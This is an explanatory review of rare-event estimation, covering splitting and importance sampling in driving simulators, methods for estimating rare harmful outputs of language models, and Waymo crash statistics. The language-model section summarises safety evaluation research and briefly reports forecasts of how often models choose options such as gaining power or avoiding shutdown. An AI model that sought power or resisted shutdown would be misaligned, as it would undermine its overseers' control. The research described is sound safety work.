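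Norden and colleagues estimated one failure per 1,250 simulated miles, a much higher rate than the average German driver's one accident in about three million miles. But they counted any time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure, even if the cars never touched. Every simulated mile had five other cars nearby, and the simulation lacked the radar that most cars with openpilot have and the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

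Some of the failures would have been hard to find by testing parts separately. In one, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead. The planning software used that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the other car. A fault tree with separate boxes for perception and planning could easily have missed this failure.

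### Checking the estimates against plain runs

Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, simulated two self-driving cars that move into the same middle lane from opposite sides. One of them notices the other once it comes close enough, and may then turn back. The researchers drew six nested ellipses around each car and used the overlap of each successive pair as the levels for splitting. Overlap of the smallest pair counted as a collision. They varied how far the car's awareness extends:

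| Size of the awareness area (multiple of the smallest ellipse) | Splitting | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

The methods agree well in the top two rows. Zaker and colleagues take the zeros in the other rows as evidence that splitting is much more precise, but the zero in the third row may instead mean that the splitting estimate is wrong. A plain estimate of exactly 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ requires at least a million runs. With that many runs for the third row, a true probability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ would produce about eight collisions on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 2,000. Either they made fewer plain runs for that row or splitting gave too high an answer.

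The table also shows how sensitive such numbers can be. Extending the awareness area by 10% lowers the collision probability about 350-fold.

*Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) extends splitting from collisions to injuries. Its score measures how much of its braking ability the car needs to avoid a crash and, if a crash happens, how fast the cars collide. Published injury curves convert the collision speed into the chance of a serious or a critical injury, so a single set of runs can estimate the probability of each.

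One study fitted a statistical model with 15 variables to 12,443 recorded cut-ins, in which another car moves into the lane ahead, and sampled from the part of the model that caused the most collisions. It tested an adaptive cruise control whose range was deliberately limited to 30 meters. With its full range, the system failed so rarely that checking the result by plain simulation would have taken billions of runs.

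| | Splitting (average of 36 repeats) | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | (21 ± 2.5) × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Critical injury or worse | (2.2 ± 0.28) × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Runs | about 96,000 per repeat | 193 million |

Splitting needed 2,000 times fewer runs, but its estimates were three to four times too high. The spread across the 36 repeats was only 12% to 13%, so it did not reveal the error. Overestimating the probability is safer than underestimating it, but the next error may not be an overestimate.

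Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that splitting may give a higher estimate for critical injuries because it reaches very severe crashes that plain runs miss. Such crashes can explain little of the gap, because their combined probability under splitting is at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the two estimates differ by 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The formula for combining the levels may be a likelier cause. The published formula assumes that 10% of runs pass each level, but only 5% passed the first. If the calculation also used 10% there, that would double the splitting estimates and explain a good part of the gap.

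The search also found crashes that resulted from a flaw in the traffic model. The model did not require the other car to start in the adjacent lane, so in some of the worst crashes the car "cutting in" was already almost directly ahead.

### Searching for failures in a commercial truck

Most of these studies tested fairly simple or deliberately weakened driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues at Stanford and Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. They treated the planner as a black box, so the search method used only the inputs it supplied and the truck's behavior.

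In the test scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. At every time step, the simulator adds random noise to the position at which the truck perceives that vehicle. The noise is normally distributed. Its standard deviation along the road is 1 meter plus 2% of the distance, or 2 meters for a vehicle 50 meters ahead. The sideways standard deviation starts at 0.2 meters and grows slightly with distance.

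Plain simulation with this noise produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. With the same noise, a simple textbook model of a driver crashed in 40% of runs, so the noise could cause collisions. The researchers then tried two methods that learn where to search for collisions.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the noise at each step. The adversary loses points for unlikely noise. It also loses points if the run ends without a collision, and loses more the farther the truck stayed from the other vehicle. It therefore learns to cause collisions with noise that is as likely as possible.

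Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use, to produce whole sequences of noise. The method simulates a batch of sequences, retrains the model on the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, and repeats. This resembles splitting, except that a neural network generates the new samples.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise in collisions | Computing cost per collision in testing |
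|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | none | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

This is strong evidence that targeted search can find failures in good commercial software when plain simulation doesn't. Both searches, including their training, took less time than the plain runs, which took 26 hours on one machine.

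The collision rates in the table don't measure how often the truck would crash, because they mostly reflect the settings of the search. When Warner and colleagues tuned the stress testing by changing one setting at a time, its collision rate ranged from 3% to 100%. A higher penalty for failing to cause a crash generally made crashes more frequent but the noise less plausible.

Based on the average log-probabilities, a typical collision from stress testing involved noise about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less likely than one from the diffusion model. This comparison is rough because the runs may differ in length, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Stress testing also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly.

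The diffusion model's collisions are rare, even though the noise in them was about as likely as the noise in ordinary runs. Any particular sequence of noise is extremely unlikely, and harmless sequences vastly outnumber harmful ones, which is why 2,000 ordinary runs contained no collisions.

### Finding failures is not estimating their probability

Warner and colleagues mention importance sampling in their title but don't estimate a failure probability. To do so, they would have to know how likely the diffusion model was to generate each of its noise sequences, use these probabilities to weight the nine collisions that resulted, and show that the model hadn't missed other kinds of collision. Even with equal weights, nine collisions would give a relative error of at least a third.

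The study's evidence about the probability comes from its 2,000 plain runs, which produced no collisions. This implies, with 95% confidence, that the truck collides in fewer than about 0.15% of such cut-ins under the simulated noise. If the true probability were 10⁻⁶, measuring it to within 10% would take 100 million plain runs. At the study's speed and its price of $1.20 per machine-hour, those runs would take 1.3 million machine-hours and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could afford this once, but perhaps not for every type of scenario after every software update.

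The researchers set the simulated noise as an upper limit on how inaccurate the sensors may be, so that nobody has to measure real sensor noise. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This holds for the size of the errors but not for how long they last. The model draws new noise at every step, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. A badly calibrated sensor, however, might place the other vehicle a meter too far away throughout the maneuver. Each error would be within the specification, yet the probability that a hundred independent draws all fall on the same side of zero is about 10⁻³⁰. The real probability of a calibration fault is surely much higher. Warner and colleagues also leave open how well the simulator matches real driving.

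The failures can help improve the truck even if their probability is unknown. The researchers classed four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 meters per second per second, and attributed the other five to the planner. Another ten runs were near misses, with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision.

The researchers also looked for patterns in 300 collisions from stress testing. They grouped the noise sequences into three clusters, computed a typical sequence for each, and replayed these in the same and similar scenarios. Every replay caused a collision. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors. Engineers can use this to decide which sensor errors to fix first, although the clusters reflect the search method as well as the truck's weaknesses.

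### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

These studies calculate their error bars from the simulation runs themselves, so the error bars can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence for any number of runs, even if the proposal distribution misses some of the failures.

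Their method always takes a fixed share s of the draws from the ordinary distribution and the rest from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures. No weight can then exceed 1/s. This rules out the enormous weights that make the earlier example so treacherous. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

average + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3s(N − 1))

where the average is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

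The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that must brake behind another. They calculated the starting positions and speeds from which the car should be safe if it can brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². It crashed in 0.845% of cases, and the method's upper limit on the crash probability approached this figure faster than the standard limit from plain simulation. For a simulated drone with a true failure probability of about 1.37%, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain simulation. The drone's limit remained valid even though the region of suspected failures left out some real ones.

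Both test cases have failure probabilities around 1%. Rarer failures are harder because the formula's last term depends only on the number of runs, the share s and the confidence level. With s = 10% and 95% confidence, it is about 86/N. In the example with the normal variable, reducing this term to the true failure probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 300 million runs, nearly as many as plain sampling needs for a 10% error. The 570 draws were enough only because the analyst assumed that there were no failures elsewhere. Without that assumption, a guarantee depends mainly on the ordinary draws, and rare failures require many of them.

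### What testers in industry say

For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at an unnamed carmaker. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars. Sixteen of the papers propose ways to generate dangerous scenarios for testing driving software, but only one of the sixteen, which uses subset simulation, also estimates a failure probability.

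The practitioners said they already use similar techniques. Their main reservation was that realistic scenarios have too many variables, which also makes importance weights unstable. They doubted that some of the generated scenarios were realistic, and preferred methods that learn from recorded traffic. Many of their own scenarios are replays of recorded drives, which they can't freely change, so they couldn't yet run some of the proposed searches at scale.

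The practitioners also did not agree on how much testing is enough. They raised twelve open questions, which five colleagues rated by importance. The two rated highest were about end-to-end driving software, in which one neural network handles most of the driving task. One was how this design changes testing, and the other was how to argue that the testing is complete. How to validate the simulators was rated nearly as important.

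In one paper in the review, a simulated pedestrian wore a specially printed T-shirt designed to confuse the driving software. The practitioners found this highly relevant because, in practice, they had seen such software partly or entirely miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

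## Rare outputs of language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have failures that are too rare to count in advance but still happen because people use the models so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. Failures can do more harm when the model works as an agent that runs code or manages files, since a single bad action could delete a company's database.

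### Sampling the real system

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Developers of language models don't need a separate system model, because they can run the language model itself as often as their computing resources allow. They can also calculate exactly how likely it is to produce any given text, so the weights in importance sampling are exact. By contrast, someone who simulates a truck's sensor errors has to assume how likely each sequence of errors is.

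However, developers still have to assume what users will ask, and this assumption plays the same role as the exposure distribution in driving. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model breaks its safety rules across a population of users, a chosen fraction of whom are trying to cause violations. If ordinary users almost never cause one, raising that fraction from 0.1% to 1% makes the estimate about ten times higher. Agents also interact with files, websites and other programs, so developers again need a simulated environment to test them before release.

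### Three different probabilities

Suppose that users send a million different requests equally often, and that the model fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on 999,999 of them and with probability 10% on the remaining one. This example shows the difference between three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is a failure on a random request? | about 10⁻⁷ |
| How likely is a failure on one particular ordinary request? | 10⁻⁹ |
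| How likely is a failure on the worst of 1,000 random requests? | 10⁻⁹, almost certainly |
| How likely is a failure on the worst of 10 million random requests? | 10%, almost certainly |

A test with 1,000 requests would probably miss a rare dangerous request, even if engineers measured the failure probability of each tested request perfectly. Researchers have mostly studied the probability of failure over random inputs, the probability of failure over random outputs for a fixed input, and the growth of the worst case separately. An estimate of one doesn't give the others.

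### Random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the small probability that, on a random input, a model's most likely next token is a particular target token. They always took the most likely token, so the input was the only source of randomness.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or random English words. To find the true probabilities, the study ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. It then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate the probabilities of 256 target tokens. These probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, too small to measure by counting in that many runs.

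Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the target. One adjusts the probabilities at each position of the input separately. The other changes one token at a time in a long chain, so it can find combinations of tokens that together produce the target.

Another method uses many random inputs instead of searching. It records the model's internal state just before the output for each input, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 recorded states give some 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

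The two search methods were the most accurate, followed by the recombination method, and all three beat plain sampling. Of the two search methods, adjusting positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the chain worked better on the larger ones. The reference values for the rarest targets are rough, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of about 50%.

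Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for inputs, because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but treating the codes as random gives the right probability.

The recombination method assumes that the two parts of the internal state are independent, the kind of assumption that failed for separately written programs. Parulekar and Liu (2026) argue in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this assumption mainly leads to overestimates for rare events. They also found that the search methods often give an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton had corrected for such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody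 would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to the internal states. If underestimates and overestimates cost about the same, their method beats recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. If underestimates cost much more, recombination can win because it tends to guess too high. Wu and Hilton's own score has this asymmetry. With a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty is

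p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A safety auditor may well prefer to err on the high side, but could also do so by multiplying a less biased estimate by a safety factor.

### Random outputs for one input

A language model can answer the same request differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

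Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities of this kind, down to 10⁻⁹. They gave GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) the opening "Once upon a time" and asked Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) for a story. In most of their 319 events, a given token appears in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. For example, "ThumbnailImage" appears in about four in a billion 50-token continuations by GPT-2 Small. In the other events, three given words all appear, or a simple classifier rates the text as profane.

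Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model with altered parameters. Over 300 rounds of training, the copy learns to give the target token a higher probability, with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. If the penalty is too small, the copy learns a few ways of reaching the target and neglects the rest, which is how importance sampling misses a failure region; if it is too large, the copy rarely reaches the target. The software therefore adjusts the penalty after each round according to how unequal the importance weights are. After training, the researchers draw texts from the copy and reweight them.

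The researchers needed accurate reference values to check the estimates. Counting how often a token appeared would have taken about 10¹¹ runs for a 10% error at a probability of 10⁻⁹. Instead, they ran the original model about a million times and, in each run, added up the probabilities it gave the target token at every step until the token appeared. If the model gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten steps, the run contributes 10⁻⁹, even though the token never appears. The reference values had an error of about 1% for the rarest tokens reported for each model.

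The table shows how many runs GPT-2 Small needed for 95% of the estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Event | Probability | Plain runs | Runs with the altered copy | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token within 50 tokens (average of ten such tokens) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in this order within 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
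| The same three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in this order within 10 tokens | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | none (about 60 times slower) |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, computing time fell more than 800-fold at all three text lengths and every accuracy level shown. In the first row, it fell from 25 days to about 37 minutes. For common events, training the copy takes far more computing time than it saves, as in some of the driving studies.

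This is strong evidence that the method works for single tokens, but the method is least useful for these events. At the paper's timings, the million reference runs for 50-token texts would take about six and a half hours and give accurate probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. Yang and colleagues left this shortcut out of the comparison because it depends on the simple structure of these events. The savings are already much smaller for three words, and single tokens in 10-token texts took about four times as many runs with Gemma-2 as with GPT-2 Small.

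The researchers measured error in factors of ten because the usual measure, the mean squared relative error, penalizes an underestimate by at most 1, however severe it is, but penalizes an estimate 100 times too high by 9,801. In one comparison, the token with the largest improvement over plain sampling on the usual measure had the worst estimates, most of them far too low.

### Other methods on the rarest events

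Several other methods appeared in 2026, and those that Yang and colleagues tested struggled with the rarest events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly cuts a text at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest, favoring texts with a higher score. Yang and colleagues ran this method on five of their tokens, with 38% more computing time than their own method.

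| True probability | Altered copy | Repeated rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The zeros are worrying because the rewriting method can pass its standard convergence check without ever reaching the event. But the rival team ran the comparison and didn't tune the settings for each token, so the method might have done better with more favorable settings.

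In its classical form, the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used for highway driving, never produced a particular token with a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ during training. A method that copies promising half-finished texts was no better on average than plain sampling for ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, because the copies soon came from only a few beginnings.

Liu and colleagues also copy promising texts, but they sort unfinished texts into groups and keep some from every group. They proved that their estimate is correct on average however they form the groups. On several safety-related tasks, with both small and large models, their method was more efficient than plain sampling. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 samples for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain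 samples per request, which can't confirm probabilities much below 10⁻⁴. Their method also needs examples of the behavior in advance, which are hard to get if the behavior almost never happens.

### From a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models. For each query, they measured the probability that the model responds with a given unwanted behavior, then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

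The researchers found that the highest probability of the rare output among n queries grows fairly regularly with n. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches, then −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

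They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each to check the forecasts. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

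Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation but misses other sentences that give the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts were more accurate. They also forecast how often a model given different instructions would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

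The longest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT messages requires a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales with only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic to me because a line fitted to ten points becomes less certain the further it is extended, and in one application their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

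They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without an attempt to get around the safeguards, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Users who adapt to the model would change that probability further, and they would not be a random sample.

### Recognizing a failure

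A computer can easily check whether a text contains "ThumbnailImage". Wu and Hilton concede that single-token events are unrealistic, because a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The failures that matter are usually long texts or sequences of actions, so the developer needs an automatic judge, often another language model, to classify each output as a failure or not.

The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a billion times, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The measured probability is then about 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times too high because almost all the flagged answers are the judge's mistakes. Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because a proposal that makes flagged answers common will also make the judge's mistakes common. People could check the flagged answers, but they would have to read enough of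 them to find the few real failures. Similarly, when hostile users were a very small share of the population, most of the error in Wang and colleagues' estimates came from harmless requests that looked like violations.

Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, the search isn't steered toward it, and the estimate leaves it out no matter how many samples the developer draws. Liu and colleagues' method helps here because developers can change the definition of a failure afterwards and still get a correct estimate from the same samples.

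For agents, the outcome may be easier to check than the text. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data, which a program could detect by comparing the files before and after. But the comparison alone wouldn't show which files were important or whether the user had asked the agent to delete them.

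## What road records show

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for analysts to measure their rates of minor crashes, and even of serious injuries, without a system model, but deaths are still too rare to measure this way.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). For 95% confidence, an analyst rules out every rate at which that chance is below 5%. The highest remaining rate satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

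λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

The bound for simulated runs without a crash also applies to miles driven without a death. After n such miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. Road traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, and setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million. A fleet would have to drive that many miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, made this calculation well known.

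Every death along the way raises the target. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that the bell curve behind earlier estimates is inaccurate for such small counts. Exact limits give these distances:

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
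| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.6 billion |

A small improvement takes much longer to demonstrate. RAND's estimate for a car 20% safer than human drivers was about 5 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets would need decades or even centuries to prove their safety, which made proof before release "an impossible proposition". At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, when its fleet was adding more than 4 million miles a week by its own count. Kalra and Paddock were still right about proof before release, because Waymo drove most of those miles in a taxi service already open to the public.

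### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compares human drivers with driverless Waymo cars that operated in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. This outside study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund.

Their main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report different incidents. During those years the US regulator, NHTSA, required companies to report any physical contact. Human drivers in most states have to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds about $1,000, and many don't report it even then. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't carry a well-known company's name.

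The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all companies, which described 977 separate incidents. Removing those that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash left 736. They judged 159 of these reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo car without a human driver. Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

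| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Waymo's estimated crash rate is higher in Austin than in the other cities, but the Austin estimate is based on only two crashes. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

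The human and Waymo miles in the overall comparison are also split differently among the cities, with Los Angeles accounting for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there lowers the human average from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%, so this difference hardly affects the result.

The researchers' reading of the reports matters much more:

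| Waymo incidents that count as crashes | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly reportable (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All driverless incidents | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it counts every scrape for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. Still, the rows show that the result depends on the researchers' judgment about which incidents count as crashes. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if they had wrongly rejected 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless incidents they rejected. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in only 16% of the rejected incidents across all companies. Counting 16% of Waymo's rejected incidents as crashes would still leave its rate 44% below the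 human rate. Waymo's cars therefore very likely crash less often than human drivers, although the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo's own published comparison covers five times as many miles. It includes crashes regardless of fault, excludes freeways, and uses human crash rates from the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published crash reductions.

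| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three is a small number of crashes, but the expected number is so large that the conclusion is still reliable. If the human crash rate is right, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%.

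Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in three cities, because its cars had none there. The rule of three puts a ceiling on each result:

| City | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Highest rate compatible with none (human rate = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 30% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 158% |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but the Atlanta record doesn't rule out that they are worse.

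Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small. The data of Teoh and colleagues allow a rough comparison with human drivers, who had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the four cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 1.1 over the 50 million miles in the study. They had none, but human drivers with the same average rate would also have none over that distance about a third of the time.

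Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three serious crashes, some of which might have been fatal. If none was, that would be good evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers, since a fleet as dangerous as they are would have less than a 0.3% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. If all three were fatal, the evidence would be weaker, since such a fleet would have a 15% chance of three or fewer.

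Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, all of whom work at Waymo, calculated how far a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Their figures for freeways are:

| Crashes | If the car is 75% safer than human drivers | If it is 25% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.8 to 6.5 million miles | 21 to 75 million miles |
| Fatal | 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles | 8.4 to 21.4 billion miles |

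City streets have more fatal crashes per mile than freeways, so a fleet driving there needs fewer miles to show that it is safer. Scaling the figures to 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles gives about 450 million miles for a car that is 75% safer. Waymo would reach that total in spring 2027 at 4 million miles a week. A car that is 25% safer would need over 5 billion miles, or 25 years at that pace. Road records will soon show whether driverless cars prevent most deaths, but they won't show a modest benefit or harm for a long time.

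Minor crashes are plentiful, but they are a poor basis for estimating deaths because minor and fatal crashes tend to be of different types. Scanlon and colleagues found that rear-end crashes make up 45% to 53% of police-reported freeway crashes but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones, while the share of single-vehicle crashes rises from 6–12% to 21–26%. A car could therefore avoid most minor collisions in slow traffic and still be no better than a human driver at staying on the road. Waymo's results are encouraging in this respect. By Waymo's count, its cars had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag inflated, when human drivers would have had 54.

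### Which human drivers

The human benchmark can be harder to establish than the car's own rate. Here are two estimates of injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco:

| Source | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The human figures differ by a factor of five, partly because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate by 47%. The remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes mostly from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, and those streets have more crashes. The figures also cover different periods.

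Waymo's method makes the human and Waymo figures more comparable, but it assumes that the national estimate of unreported crashes holds in San Francisco, and the company admits that underreporting may vary by location. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust the human figures for unreported crashes. The two studies' estimated reductions differ less than their human rates do because Waymo also counts more injuries in crashes involving its own cars.

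Police reporting may also explain why the reduction for all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable might be responsible. According to Scanlon and colleagues, California's crash database need not include police-reported crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. If so, the reductions for injury crashes should be more similar across cities. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, they are 76% in San Francisco, 77% in Los Angeles and 81% in Phoenix, though these rest on five, two and seven Waymo crashes. Los Angeles has the same state rule but no unusually low human crash rate, so local reporting practice probably matters too.

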